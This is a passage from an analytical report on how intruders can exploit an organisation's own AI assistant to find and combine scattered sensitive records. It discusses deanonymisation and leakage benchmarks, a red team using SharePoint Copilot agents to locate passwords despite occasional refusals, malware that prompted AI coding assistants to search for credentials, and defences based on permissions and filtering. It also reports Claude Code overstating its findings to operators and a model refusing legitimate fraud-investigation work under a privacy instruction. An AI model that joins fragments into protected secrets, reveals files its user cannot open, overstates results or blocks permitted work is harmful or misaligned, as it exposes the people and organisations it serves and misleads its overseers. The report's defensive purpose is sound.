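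### Finding records without knowing what they are called

A person with a search box has to guess that the quote for desks exists and then guess what its author called it. Somebody who works in facilities may know that quotes go in a folder named after the supplier, but an intruder has to browse. Embedding search removes much of the guessing because it matches meaning instead of wording. A data agent can also follow a message to the document it mentions, then continue from that document. Lahjouji and Colaco note that a more autonomous agent makes more of these choices itself, including which sources to join, and retrieves more than it returns. An intruder who uses such an agent saves time and needs to know less about the organisation.

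In *SlackBench*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how well current agents find information in a workplace. People and AI agents carried out real research projects while talking on Slack, a workplace chat service, and produced about 3,000 messages in 15 channels, with links to 14 code repositories and 9 Google Docs. People wrote or substantially rewrote about 70% of the messages. The researchers then tested 33 combinations of model and agent software on 140 questions, allowing up to 20 minutes for each question.

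Fifty-eight of the questions asked for a specific piece of information, which could be in any of the channels, repositories or documents, or on the public web. The best system, which ran the model Muse Wonder, got 81% of these right. Most systems scored below 66% across all types of question. An intruder who can ask again and rephrase would probably do better than these figures suggest. But a large company has far more than the 3,000 messages used in the test, and Li and colleagues did not give the questions to a person with a search box.

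In tests, agents that could open the exported chat files directly had success rates about 8% higher on average than agents limited to Slack's search functions. The agents with direct access apparently did better because they read whole conversations instead of isolated search results. Restricting agents to search therefore reduced their accuracy but left most of it intact.

### Matching people and projects across sources

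Most records inside a company carry names, so matching them is easy. It is harder when somebody has replaced the names with a code word or removed them, as in an anonymous staff survey or a complaint to an ethics hotline. To find out which colleague wrote an anonymous complaint, a person would have to compare its details with what many possible authors had written elsewhere. Researchers call this problem deanonymisation and have studied it mostly on public websites.

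Joining scattered records used to take specialist skill. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to named profiles on a public film site, using an algorithm they designed for the purpose. Ko, Jeong and colleagues repeated a version of this in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), using general-purpose agents that had only plain-language instructions. Each agent received a few of a person's ratings, with errors added, and had to find that person's record among 1,000.

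Given eight films, every method succeeded at least 97% of the time. Given only two, GPT-5 found the right record in 79% of cases, while the 2008 method found it in 56% to 60%, depending on its settings. Claude 4.5 found it in 53%, often failing because it left several plausible candidates unresolved. More importantly, nobody had to write a matching program for either model.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) worked with ordinary prose instead of ratings. They studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web access a description of each user. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67%), and 90% of its answers were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

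A second experiment separated the contribution of reasoning from that of search. Starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles, the system had to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. One language model summarised what each account revealed about its owner, and an embedding search picked the 100 most similar accounts. A reasoning model then chose the best match or declined to choose, and a stronger one checked the choice and stated how confident it was. Lermen and colleagues compared the methods at 99% precision, a level at which an attacker is almost never wrong:

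- An adaptation of the Netflix method identified 0.1% of the people.
- Embedding search alone identified 4.4%.
- Embedding search followed by reasoning identified 45.1%.

Search was good at narrowing the field but poor at ranking the right person first or detecting when its top result was wrong. A reader, human or AI, can notice that two accounts share three odd details unlikely to match by chance. At 90% precision the gap was smaller than at higher precision, with 26% for search alone and about 55% with reasoning. So reasoning helps most when a mistake would have serious consequences, as it would for an intruder who plans to act on the answer.

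Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly are easier to identify than most because they are not trying to hide. The agent also tried to identify the scientists in 33 interviews that the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted and published. It named 11 scientists, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports a lower proportion for the full collection of 1,250 interviews, in which another agent-based attack found verifiable evidence of identity in 53, or about 4%.

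How well text can be linked to its author depends heavily on the amount and type of text. When Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users by the films they discussed, recall at 90% precision was 3% for people with one film in common between the two samples of their posts and 48% for people with ten or more. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reports a similar spread for anonymous conversations with chatbots. An attacker willing to accept 10% of false matches could link at least one conversation to its author for 50% to 75% of the users in one dataset, but for about 10% in another.

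The writer of an anonymous staff survey comment could be harder or easier to identify than the people in these studies. A survey comment is much shorter than years of forum posts. But a company has far fewer people to choose between than Hacker News does, and recall with reasoning rose from 55% to 68% when Lermen and colleagues cut the pool from 89,000 accounts to 1,000. The intruder can also compare the comment with named messages they can read through the stolen account. None of these studies tested this inside a company.

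Lermen and colleagues argue that the models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also recognise, and that the difference is that the search now takes less effort. They say the same search could take a person hours, but they did not time anyone doing it.

### Filling the gaps

Some conclusions depend on a fact that is in none of the records. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. A person who had never been there would have to notice that the phrase was odd and look it up.

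The researchers tested the idea on 520 Reddit profiles. They first labelled the profiles by hand with attributes such as age, income, occupation and location, which took about 112 hours. GPT-4's first guess matched their labels 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2%. They estimated that GPT-4 was about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than people. Since the human labels were the answer key, the test could not have shown the model outperforming people. The labellers also had help that the model lacked, including forum names and, for difficult cases, a search engine.

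Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes places, names, dates and other identifying details. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%. The tool removed what commenters had stated but left much of what a reader could infer. It cut accuracy by 41 percentage points for the attributes that people had found easiest to spot, but by only about 8 for the hardest.

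That 2023 work used text by a single author. SlackBench includes a harder version in which the evidence is spread across conversations between several people. For each of 20 questions, Li and colleagues edited the chat history to plant a situation that no single message revealed. To make one team member a free-rider, they reassigned that person's results to others and added vague, non-committal messages in their name. The agent had to identify the free-rider. In another case, two people were coordinating privately without telling a third, which is similar to what an intruder looking for a secret project would want to find.

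The two best systems answered 83% of these questions correctly. Scores have risen quickly between model versions. In the same agent software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42%, Opus 4.7 60%, Opus 5.5 73% and Fable 5.1 83%. But the test has only twenty questions, and the software also affects scores. Opus 4.6 reached 67% in a different agent program.

### Ranking and summarising

An intruder who can open every file still has to decide what to read. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, examined half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of the energy company Enron. At ten seconds per email, a person would need about 35 working weeks to read them all. Processing the whole set with the cheapest commercial models cost $60 to $100. Without human help, a language model also found sensitive facts that depended on context, including an executive's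 affair with another employee.

Carlini and colleagues considered a criminal who has already copied someone's files and pays for the model. When an intruder uses an organisation's own assistant, the organisation pays instead, but the assistant usually retrieves selected items rather than reading the entire archive.

The assistant also gives the intruder a finished summary, which can be wrong. Forty-eight SlackBench questions had no valid answer, often because they assumed something false. One was whether a workaround had solved a problem with a particular service. A GPT model answered yes, and mentioned only at the end that this was true of a different service. GPT-6 Astra made this kind of mistake on 25% of such questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 8%. A colleague would probably spot the mix-up, but an intruder who doesn't know the organisation might miss it without checking the sources, which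 would take up some of the time saved.

### When a combination counts as a leak

Measuring compositional leakage requires a rule for deciding whether a conclusion came from the combination or was already in one of the records. Qiao and colleagues set three conditions:

1. The conclusion is sensitive.
2. No single source supports it.
3. Some set of two or more sources does support it.

In their notation, I is the user's request, O is the set of items the assistant retrieves and S is the sensitive conclusion. The symbol ⊢ means "supports with high confidence". The last two conditions then become:

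(I, {o}) ⊬ S for every single item o in O

(I, M) ⊢ S for some subset M of O with at least two items

The expense report described earlier, in which an assistant hinted to a manager that the user was job hunting, meets all three. The user's interest in leaving is sensitive because the reader is their boss. The restaurant charge shows only that somebody had lunch. The calendar shows a matching lunch, and the contact card shows that the companion recruits for a competitor, but people know recruiters for many reasons. The search about non-compete clauses comes closest to revealing the job hunt on its own, but a manager drafting a contract might make the same search. Together, the four items make a job hunt the likely explanation.

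The conditions do not require every item to be necessary. The calendar entry, the contact card and the search would probably support the conclusion without the restaurant charge, so hiding the charge would not protect anyone.

Whether records "support" a conclusion is also a matter of judgement. Qiao and colleagues had a language model apply the same test to each item alone and then to the combination, and people reviewed a sample of the results. The test does not account for what a particular reader already knows. A manager who had heard the user complain about the job might need only the contact card to reach the conclusion.

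### How often assistants give the combination away

Using these conditions, Qiao and colleagues built TOP-Bench, a set of 1,000 synthetic cases. Each case has an ordinary request and six tools the model can consult, such as a calendar or an account log. The task requires two to five of these tools, and each required tool returns both information the task needs and one fragment of the secret. The model chooses its tools, receives their stored results and writes an answer. A model that does the task properly therefore receives every fragment with little searching, so TOP-Bench mainly tests whether models join the fragments and disclose them.

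Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the secret in 88.6% of cases. The best of them, GPT-5.4, leaked in 86.4%. Qiao and colleagues combine the two results in an H-score, which is the harmonic mean of the completion rate and the share of cases without a leak. That share is 100 − 88.6 = 11.4, so:

H = (2 × 98.0 × 11.4) / (98.0 + 11.4) = 20.4

An ordinary average of 98.0 and 11.4 would be 54.7, which would make the models look mediocre instead of bad. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a model can't score well by being useful while leaking nearly everything, or by refusing everything.

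Leakage rose from 78.7% when the secret had two parts to 93.4% when it had five, even though more parts might seem harder to join. Perhaps an answer that covers five sources has more chances to mention the connection, but the study did not establish the reason.

The cases are rather artificial. In one that Qiao and colleagues publish in full, one record shows that a document contains a coded marker, and another explains what the code means. Joining them is more like looking up a word than weighing four loose hints about an acquisition. The secret was that someone's network records contained "packet addressing signals", which few people would recognise as a secret. Leakage was still 82.3% in the third of cases whose records shared the fewest words with the conclusion, so the high rate did not depend entirely on obvious wording.

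TOP-Bench shows that models readily combine fragments once they have them. Qiao and colleagues say that it does not estimate how often this causes leaks in real use. It also does not measure how often intruders try to cause them.

### Instructions, reasoning and training

When Qiao and colleagues had four of the six models reason at length before answering, leakage in the final answer fell from 89.4% to 81.4%. But the secret appeared in 82.4% of the reasoning texts, and in 11% of cases it appeared only there. If an assistant displays its reasoning, an intruder can read the secret even when the final answer omits it.

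The researchers tried three written instructions that an operator could add. The first limited answers to what the task required, the second to what suited the recipient and purpose, and the third to what privacy law and policy allowed. They also trained a model, Qwen3-32B, with a method they call TOP-Align. They trained it first on examples of complete, safe answers, and then on pairs of answers, one safe and one flawed. They tested the trained model on 500 new cases.

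| Test | Safeguard | Tasks completed | Secret leaked | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases, four models, reasoning off | None | 97.8% | 89.4% | 19.1 |
| | Best instruction | 98.7% | 86.7% | 23.4 |
| 1,000 cases, four models, reasoning on | None | 97.9% | 81.4% | 31.2 |
| | Best instruction | 94.2% | 69.8% | 45.7 |
| 500 cases, Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | None | 98.8% | 78.4% | 35.5 |
| | Best instruction | 97.8% | 74.0% | 41.1 |
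| | TOP-Align | 97.4% | 64.8% | 51.7 |

With reasoning off, the three instructions raised the H-score by an average of 3.4 points on the main set. On the 500 new cases, they raised it by 5.0 points, while training with TOP-Align raised it by 16.2. Qiao and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is not enough, which is fair because every version still leaked in most cases. But the advantage of training over instructions may be smaller than it looks. With reasoning on, the instructions raised the H-score by 11 to 15 points, and nobody tested TOP-Align in that mode. The 500 new cases also came from the same construction process as the training material, which tends to inflate a trained model's score.

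Qiao and colleagues suspect that models leak because their training rewards complete and helpful answers. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) offers some support for this, because training research agents only to do their tasks better made them leak more company information through their web searches.

### When the user asks for the secret

Qiao and colleagues tested only innocent users in TOP-Bench, whereas the intruder in the facilities account asks for the protected conclusion itself. This undermines safeguards that tell or train a model to disclose only what the task requires, because the intruder's task requires disclosing that conclusion. A model using TOP-Align could handle expense reports perfectly and still answer the intruder's question.

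Ko and colleagues provide better evidence on this point, because they kept the data the same and changed only the request. Each case has two datasets of ten records, one with identifiers and one anonymous, and exactly one person appears in both. In one version, the user asks a business question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. In another, the user asks the agent to find anyone who appears in both datasets. In the third, the user specifies a customer and asks for that person's anonymous record. The table shows how often each model identified the right person.

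| Request | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business question | 13% | 77% | 40% |
| Find anybody who is in both tables | 85% | 92% | 48% |
| Find a specified person | 85% | 98% | 72% |
| Find a specified person, with a privacy instruction in place | 2% | 3% | 20% |

GPT-5 usually made the match when asked to, but it looks careful when tested only with the business question. A test with innocent users can therefore seriously understate what an intruder would get from the same model. Stating the aim openly does not always help the attacker. In Ko and colleagues' tests, every model made the match more often when the user asked for it outright, but most of the models in Wang and colleagues' database attacks leaked less when given one broad goal.

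The privacy instruction worked far better here than the instructions in TOP-Bench did, probably because it forbade linking records to people instead of relying on the model to judge what a task required. When the user specified a person, the instruction lowered GPT-5's task-completion score only from 0.87 to 0.82, but it lowered Claude 4.5's from 0.99 to 0.45 because that model began refusing legitimate work. One of the requests came from a user who suspected a customer of posting anonymous reviews to inflate a product's ratings. A fraud team has good reason to ask whether the reviews were the customer's, and an intruder could ask in the same words.

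An intruder could also avoid asking the assistant outright to identify someone, and instead split the task into requests that each look like ordinary office work. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can reliably detect deanonymisation, because their own method consisted of summarising profiles, searching for similar ones and ranking the results.

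## What intruders have done with a victim's own assistant

Researchers have shown that current models can join scattered records when asked. There is much less evidence that real intruders use a victim's own assistant for this. The available accounts come from penetration testers, security vendors and a few investigations of real attacks. They describe AI tools helping intruders find files and reach other computers, but none documents an intruder using the victim's assistant to work out a secret that no single record contained.

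### A red team searches SharePoint

The most detailed account comes from a red team, a group hired to attack an organisation's systems and find weaknesses. *Exploiting Copilot AI for SharePoint* (Barradell-Johns, 2025) describes how testers at the British security company Pen Test Partners use Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, once they control an employee's account.

SharePoint is Microsoft's platform for internal web pages and shared files. It also stores files shared in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. The testers regularly find password spreadsheets, exported emails and private encryption keys on SharePoint, often open to staff who don't need them. Red teams used to find such things by clicking through sites and searching for obvious words, which works badly when the useful page is filed under an internal project name that an outsider wouldn't know.

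If an organisation has Copilot licences, each SharePoint site gets a built-in agent by default that answers questions about its pages and files. Barradell-Johns notes that organisations often don't realise they have these agents. The red team used them mainly as a cleverer search tool, and found passwords, the names of internal servers, the addresses of useful applications, and old security-test reports that might list unfixed flaws. The agents sometimes refused requests that looked malicious, but this didn't stop the team.

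The testers also asked how internal systems worked and what the organisation's acronyms and jargon meant. An ordinary search can't help much with that, because it returns pages written for people who already know the terms.

Barradell-Johns says agents can "drastically increase" the chances of finding useful information. The claim carries some weight as a practitioner's judgement, but Barradell-Johns gives no search times, no count of assessments and no comparison with a tester using ordinary search.

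Most of the team's findings were not compositional leakage either. A password file contains the secret itself, so the agent only has to find it. Explaining how a system works is closer to compositional leakage, since the answer may draw on several pages, but Barradell-Johns gives no example of a combined answer that revealed something the pages did not.

A built-in agent is poorly suited to producing one, because it covers a single site. In the facilities case, no single site's agent could have reached all four records, since one was in a calendar and another in an email. An agent that staff set up to search several sites could reach more of them, and Copilot's general chat, which also searches mail, might reach all four.

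### Whether faster search is a vulnerability

Tony Redmond, a Microsoft 365 specialist, found the test disappointing and argued in Office 365 IT Pros' *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* that it revealed nothing new. Attackers have to sign in as a licensed user before they can use Copilot, so the organisation's defences have already failed by then. The organisation probably should have required multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password. Once inside, attackers can use Copilot to read only what that account may read. On this view, if an intruder finds a list of passwords, whoever left it there and whoever set the permissions are to blame.

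But Redmond also accepts that Copilot makes searching much easier for attackers and lets a skilled one retrieve data "faster than ever before". The two sides therefore agree about what the assistant does, but disagree about whether its speed counts as a weakness when the permissions haven't changed.

The time an assistant saves should count, because most intruders have limited time. As an invented example, suppose intruders keep a stolen account for two days on average, with the same chance of losing it in every hour. If finding a certain file by hand takes a week, only about 3% will last long enough to find it. If the assistant cuts the search to an hour, about 98% will. The organisation with the assistant would lose the file about thirty times as often, even though the permission table is identical in both cases. The effect would be far smaller for a file that a keyword search finds in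 two minutes.

Multifactor authentication reduces the number of stolen accounts, and Microsoft is right to recommend it. But it does not stop a dishonest employee, who passes every sign-in check because the account is their own.

Redmond's argument is strongest for password files, which nobody should keep on a shared site and which can be deleted without loss. It is weaker for the facilities records. Staff need those for their work, so tightening permissions, as Redmond advises, would not stop somebody from asking the assistant what the records meant.

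One incident also complicates the claim that Copilot finds only what a user can already open. The red team found a password file next to an encrypted spreadsheet of extremely sensitive information. SharePoint blocked the account they controlled from opening or downloading the password file, but the agent displayed its contents, and the passwords unlocked the spreadsheet. Barradell-Johns said the account had permission to view the file but no working way to do so, and that the team had not yet established exactly why.

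Redmond suspected a policy that blocks downloads, and added that Excel's default encryption is too weak to keep Microsoft's search index from reading a spreadsheet. The warning about encryption is useful but doesn't fit this case, because the agent displayed the separate list of passwords. Whatever the cause, the account's formal permissions allowed more than its user could do in practice, and the agent used those permissions. An organisation that relies on a blocked download button to protect a file should check whether its assistant follows the same restriction.

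### A vendor's warning

Security vendors describe the danger in stronger terms. Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* (2026) argues that an intruder no longer has to browse folders with names like "Legal" or "Board", because Copilot will find and summarise their contents on request. Varonis identifies excess permissions as the real vulnerability. It has a commercial interest in that view because it sells software that finds and removes them, but Microsoft gives much the same advice without selling the same product.

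According to the company, too many people could always open too many files, but this used to be less of a problem because an attacker might never have found a board presentation three levels down in a SharePoint site. This resembles the Supreme Court's reasoning about practical obscurity.

Varonis is less convincing on whether criminals are doing this already. It says attackers "have noticed" and cites two advertisements from brokers who sell access to corporate accounts. Such advertisements usually list the victim's industry, its revenue and the type of access for sale, but Varonis doesn't report that either one mentioned Copilot. It argues that accounts with Copilot are becoming more valuable "whether the sellers realise it or not", and expects brokers to start charging extra for them. Buyers paying extra would be good evidence that they were using the assistants, but Varonis reports no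 prices.

It also cites its own attack, Reprompt, which took over a signed-in user's Copilot session after a single click. Like SearchLeak (2026), Reprompt needs no stolen account, so it shows another way to gain access but little about what intruders do with accounts they already hold.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that intruders leave assistants alone, because few organisations would notice an intruder using one. Barradell-Johns found that even mature organisations weren't monitoring their agents for malicious use, beyond tracking spending. Varonis adds that many existing alerts are triggered when people open files directly, and that questions to Copilot leave different records. A company could investigate a theft thoroughly and never learn that the thief had first asked its assistant where to look.

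### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state group, and North Korea denied any role. Binance published its own account on 3 November, which mentions an internal AI tool.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises that account in detail. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold and send its currency, downloaded a tampered copy of a common developer tool. Binance detected the problem, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. In September, a second engineer went through a series of fake job interviews and was persuaded to download a coding assignment onto a work computer. The assignment contained malware that Binance's security software missed.

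On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer to get into the internal AI tool, then used the tool to compromise the computers of the wallet engineer from June and a software engineer who also worked on the wallets. Nine days later, the attackers logged on to the software engineer's computer and used credentials stolen from the wallet engineer to run a malicious script. Five of Binance's wallets began sending currency to the attackers.

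In what Binance has made public, the AI tool appears only as a means of getting from one computer to two others. Nothing there shows the attackers using it to analyse or combine information. Binance has not explained what kind of tool it was, what it could access or what the attackers did with it.

*Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) quotes Binance as listing "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods. The word "compromised" is weak evidence that they tampered with the tool or took control of it, whereas an intruder who causes compositional leakage only has to ask questions of an assistant that is working as intended. An AI agent allowed to run commands on engineers' machines would have been useful to the attackers, as would a tool that stored other people's login details. Binance later rebuilt the tool and its access controls,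 which would make sense if the tool had too much access, but a company would probably rebuild any system that attackers had entered.

It is also possible that the attackers asked the tool for information, such as how the wallet team's computers were set up, which would be closer to the red team's use of SharePoint agents. But the attackers had less need to ask about people. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had learned the first engineer's responsibilities and colleagues from the infection in June, four months before they touched the AI tool.

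Some of the coverage attributed more to the AI tool than Binance did. Constantin opens by saying that the hackers used it "to take control of the exchange's wallets". According to Binance's timeline, the tool helped the hackers reach two computers, and they attacked the wallets nine days later with stolen credentials.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argued that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. Segal said none of the other steps required a model. Those steps were a poisoned software package, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad.

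Segal is right about those steps, but the step that involved the AI tool may not have required a model either. If the attackers used the tool because it had access to other engineers' computers, any management software with the same access would have worked just as well. In that case, the theft shows the danger of giving an internal tool too much power and has little to do with a model's ability to reason.

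A full technical report could settle this if it described the tool's permissions and reproduced or summarised what the attackers asked it to do. In its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, Binance promised a detailed post-mortem once it had finished investigating and verified the facts. Four days later, it gave an account of what its "current investigation" indicated, and Greig reports that it hired a security company to check its findings. No fuller report appears to have followed.

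### Malware that called on the victim's AI

Segal described the Binance theft as the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. A smaller attack had raised it fourteen months earlier, on 26 August 2025, when attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. Developers who installed these versions also installed malware.

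Security companies including StepSecurity and Wiz found that the malware checked each computer for AI coding assistants made by Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If it found one, it prompted the assistant to search the disk for files that might contain cryptocurrency wallets or credentials. The malware then posted the stolen data publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, under the victims' accounts.

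In this case, the attackers had the victim's AI do some of their searching. This is attractive because someone who writes malware for thousands of strangers can't know how each of them arranges their files. A fixed program can check the usual places, but a model might also recognise that an oddly named file is worth taking.

But the assistants caused only part of the damage. The malware also collected access tokens and keys with ordinary code, so developers without an AI assistant lost credentials too. Some assistants refused the instruction. The others only had to list promising files, not work out what the files revealed together. Each ran on one developer's computer, with no connection to a whole organisation's mail and calendars. The Nx attack is good evidence that intruders will use whatever AI they find on a victim's machine, but it doesn't show whether they would use it to draw conclusions.

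### Intruders who bring their own model

Criminals have used AI to analyse stolen information, but in the clearest cases they brought the model themselves. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes an extortion operation that used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminals used the agent to help decide which data to take, then to analyse the victims' financial records and work out how much to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

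In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets and broke into a small number of them. Claude Code queried the victims' databases and sorted the results by their value as intelligence. It also overstated its findings, sometimes presenting public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its work.

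North Korean groups may have similar habits. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe these hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. That belief is about their general methods, and Binance doesn't mention the attackers using a model of their own in its account.

These cases suggest a serious objection to worrying about the victim's assistant at all. An intruder who can copy data out of an organisation can analyse it elsewhere, with any model and for as long as they like. Removing the assistant would not prevent this, and the organisation would lose any chance to refuse or record the intruder's questions.

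The objection holds when the data is small and easy to export. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, an intruder could copy a 2-gigabyte mailbox in under three minutes. Having a model read it would be cheap, since Carlini and colleagues processed half a million emails for $60 to $100. The facilities team's records would fit this description, because they are only a calendar, some emails and two or three files. An intruder who could export them and had a capable model would hardly need the company's assistant.

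A larger collection of 2 terabytes would take about 44 hours to copy at the same speed, and many companies watch for transfers of that size. The assistant works where the data already is, using an index that the organisation has built and paid for. Running 50 million emails through an outside model would cost $6,000 to $10,000 at the price Carlini and colleagues found. A gang hoping for a $500,000 ransom could afford that, but an employee who only wants to know about one deal would probably not go to the trouble.

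An intruder can often use both the organisation's search index and a model that the organisation can't control. They can ask the assistant which files concern the subject, copy only those, perhaps 40, and give them to their own model. Because so few files are copied, blocking large transfers doesn't by itself make the assistant safe.

Sometimes an intruder has nothing useful to copy. The payroll database gives managers only totals, so an intruder in a manager's account can't export the salaries behind them. The intruder's own model could plan the questions and subtract one total from another, but the intruder would still have to get the totals from the company's system.

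Exporting documents can also be harder for an employee than for a hacker. Some companies let staff read documents on a work laptop but stop them from downloading files or sending them to outside services. A dishonest employee there can't easily give 500 documents to another model, but they can ask the company's assistant a question and remember a two-sentence answer. If they want to follow a negotiation, they can ask again next week, when an exported copy would be out of date.

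Comparing the assistant with an ordinary search box therefore overstates how much it helps some intruders. Without the assistant, a well-equipped attacker would still have the search box, the ability to copy files and a strong model of their own. For that attacker, the assistant may add only some speed and a ready-made index. The attackers at Binance had months to prepare and malware on several engineers' computers, and they would probably have managed without help reading files. The assistant makes a much bigger difference to someone with a borrowed password and one afternoon, or to an employee who can read all the files but can't copy them.

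## Limiting what the assistant can reach

An intruder with a stolen password can learn only from what the assistant will read for that account. One defence is therefore to limit what the assistant can read, which depends first on whose permissions it uses.

### Whose permissions the assistant uses

Suppose the intruder in the facilities account asks which suppliers the company plans to drop. The answer is in a procurement file that facilities staff can't open.

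In one design, the assistant acts as the signed-in user. When it contacts the file store, it presents a token, a short-lived digital pass showing that it is working for the employee. The file store checks the employee's permissions, leaves out the procurement file and logs the employee's name. Microsoft's Copilot "always works as the signed in user", according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025).

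In the other design, the assistant signs in to the file store with its own service account. This account serves the whole company, so it can open anything that any employee might need. The intruder's question reaches the assistant with the employee's name attached, but the assistant passes only the search and its own credentials to the file store. The file store checks whether the service account may open the procurement file, finds that it may, and returns the file. Unless the assistant's own software also checks the employee's permissions, the intruder gets the answer.

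Security specialists call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when a person with few privileges gets it to use its greater privileges for them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, mentions a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings instead of only the requesting user's. The agencies add that the logs of such an attack look legitimate because they record a trusted agent's actions. Wang and colleagues found that the database agents they attacked also used connections shared between users.

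Organisations often choose the weaker design because it is quick. In *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology note that giving an agent a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a trial running. Some employees give an agent their own password, and then nobody can tell from the logs which of them did something. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend that each agent have its own identity, tied to the identity of the user it works for. A file store that can check both identities can then give the assistant less access than it gives the person.

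### Filtering before and after the search

An assistant usually searches an index instead of the original files. The index holds copies of their text, cut into short passages, and each copy needs the same permissions as its source. Microsoft's search enforces permissions with a filter that Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Announces Restricted SharePoint Search* (2024) calls "security trimming".

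One method is to store a list of permitted groups with each passage, so that the search skips anything the user may not read. But the list is a copy of the file store's permissions and can be out of date. If a manager removes someone from a project at noon and the index updates overnight, the assistant can keep quoting the project's files to that person until then. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this method as brittle when rules are complex or change often, because a change affects every passage. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends checking permissions again just before the text reaches the model. This would catch an outdated list, provided the second check consulted the file store and not the same list.

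The assistant can instead search everything and discard the forbidden results afterwards. This is easier to build, but the search still retrieves forbidden text, and a single faulty filter would pass it to the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates this method as insufficient on its own and uses it only as a second line of defence.

Filtering results after the search can also miss files that the user is allowed to see. Suppose an index holds 2 million passages and the account may read 20,000 of them, or 1%. The search fetches the 100 closest matches from the whole index. If permitted passages are no more likely to match than others, about one of the 100 passes the filter, and the search would have to fetch about 1,000 to end up with ten. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, call the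 ratio of all passages to permitted ones the inflation factor. Here it is 100, and the number of candidates the search must examine grows in proportion to it. In practice more results would pass, because people mostly ask about their own work, but the search could still miss permitted files. Han and colleagues point out that in a hospital, missing a permitted record could change a treatment decision.

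A separate index for each role needs no filter, but it duplicates every file that roles share. Han and colleagues calculated that, in an example with 10,000 items and three roles, separate indexes would hold 15,000 copies. Duplicating only some of the shared items reduced this to 12,000 while avoiding much of the wasted searching.

With structured records, the database can apply the permission rule to each row before returning it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for retrieval systems, reports a test in which this check cut leakage between customers sharing a system from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. At 0.2%, 1,000 queries would produce only about two leaks, so the test is weak evidence. A better reason to rely on the database is that its rule does not depend on a model's judgement.

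Models are much less reliable at withholding protected text once they have read it. *Contextual Candour* (2026) tested models that were given material of mixed sensitivity and a policy on what to disclose to each role. The open model Qwen-2.5-14B had a leakage rate of 46.5% with the policy in its instructions. The rate fell to 33.8% when Qwen checked its own answers, to 10.4% when the stronger GPT-5.1 checked them, and to 6.3% when Qwen was trained for the task. Lahjouji and Colaco report that even strong models handle conflicting permissions poorly, and describe a safer arrangement in which separate software checks a model's database query against the policy before running it.

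### Why permissions are wider than the job

Even a perfect filter only enforces the existing permissions, which tend to widen over the years. Somebody opens a folder to the whole company for one meeting and never restricts it again. A sharing link keeps working after the project ends. An employee moves from payroll to facilities but stays in the payroll group because nobody is responsible for reviewing its members. Employees complain when they can't open a file they need, but they rarely report access they don't need, so few people notice these problems.

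Some files were safe only because few people knew about them. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes a budgeting site at an invented company, Contoso Electronics. Most employees don't know that the site exists, so its owner never set proper permissions. When a marketing specialist asks Copilot about budgets, Copilot uses that site to answer. The permissions allow this because the specialist already had access to the site.

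Reliable figures on how often this happens are hard to find. Kiteworks' *CISA Drew the Red Lines on Agentic AI* says that 63% of organisations can't enforce limits on the purposes for which AI agents use data, and 55% can't isolate AI systems from the wider network. Both figures come from Kiteworks' own 2026 forecast, and the company sells data controls. They also cover only missing controls, so they don't show how many files the wrong people can open.

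An organisation can roughly estimate its excess access by comparing the files each account can open with those its holder has opened in the past year. This will overstate the excess, because people need some files only in an emergency or once every few years, but it will still show which accounts and sites to examine first.

### Cleaning up permissions or hiding sites

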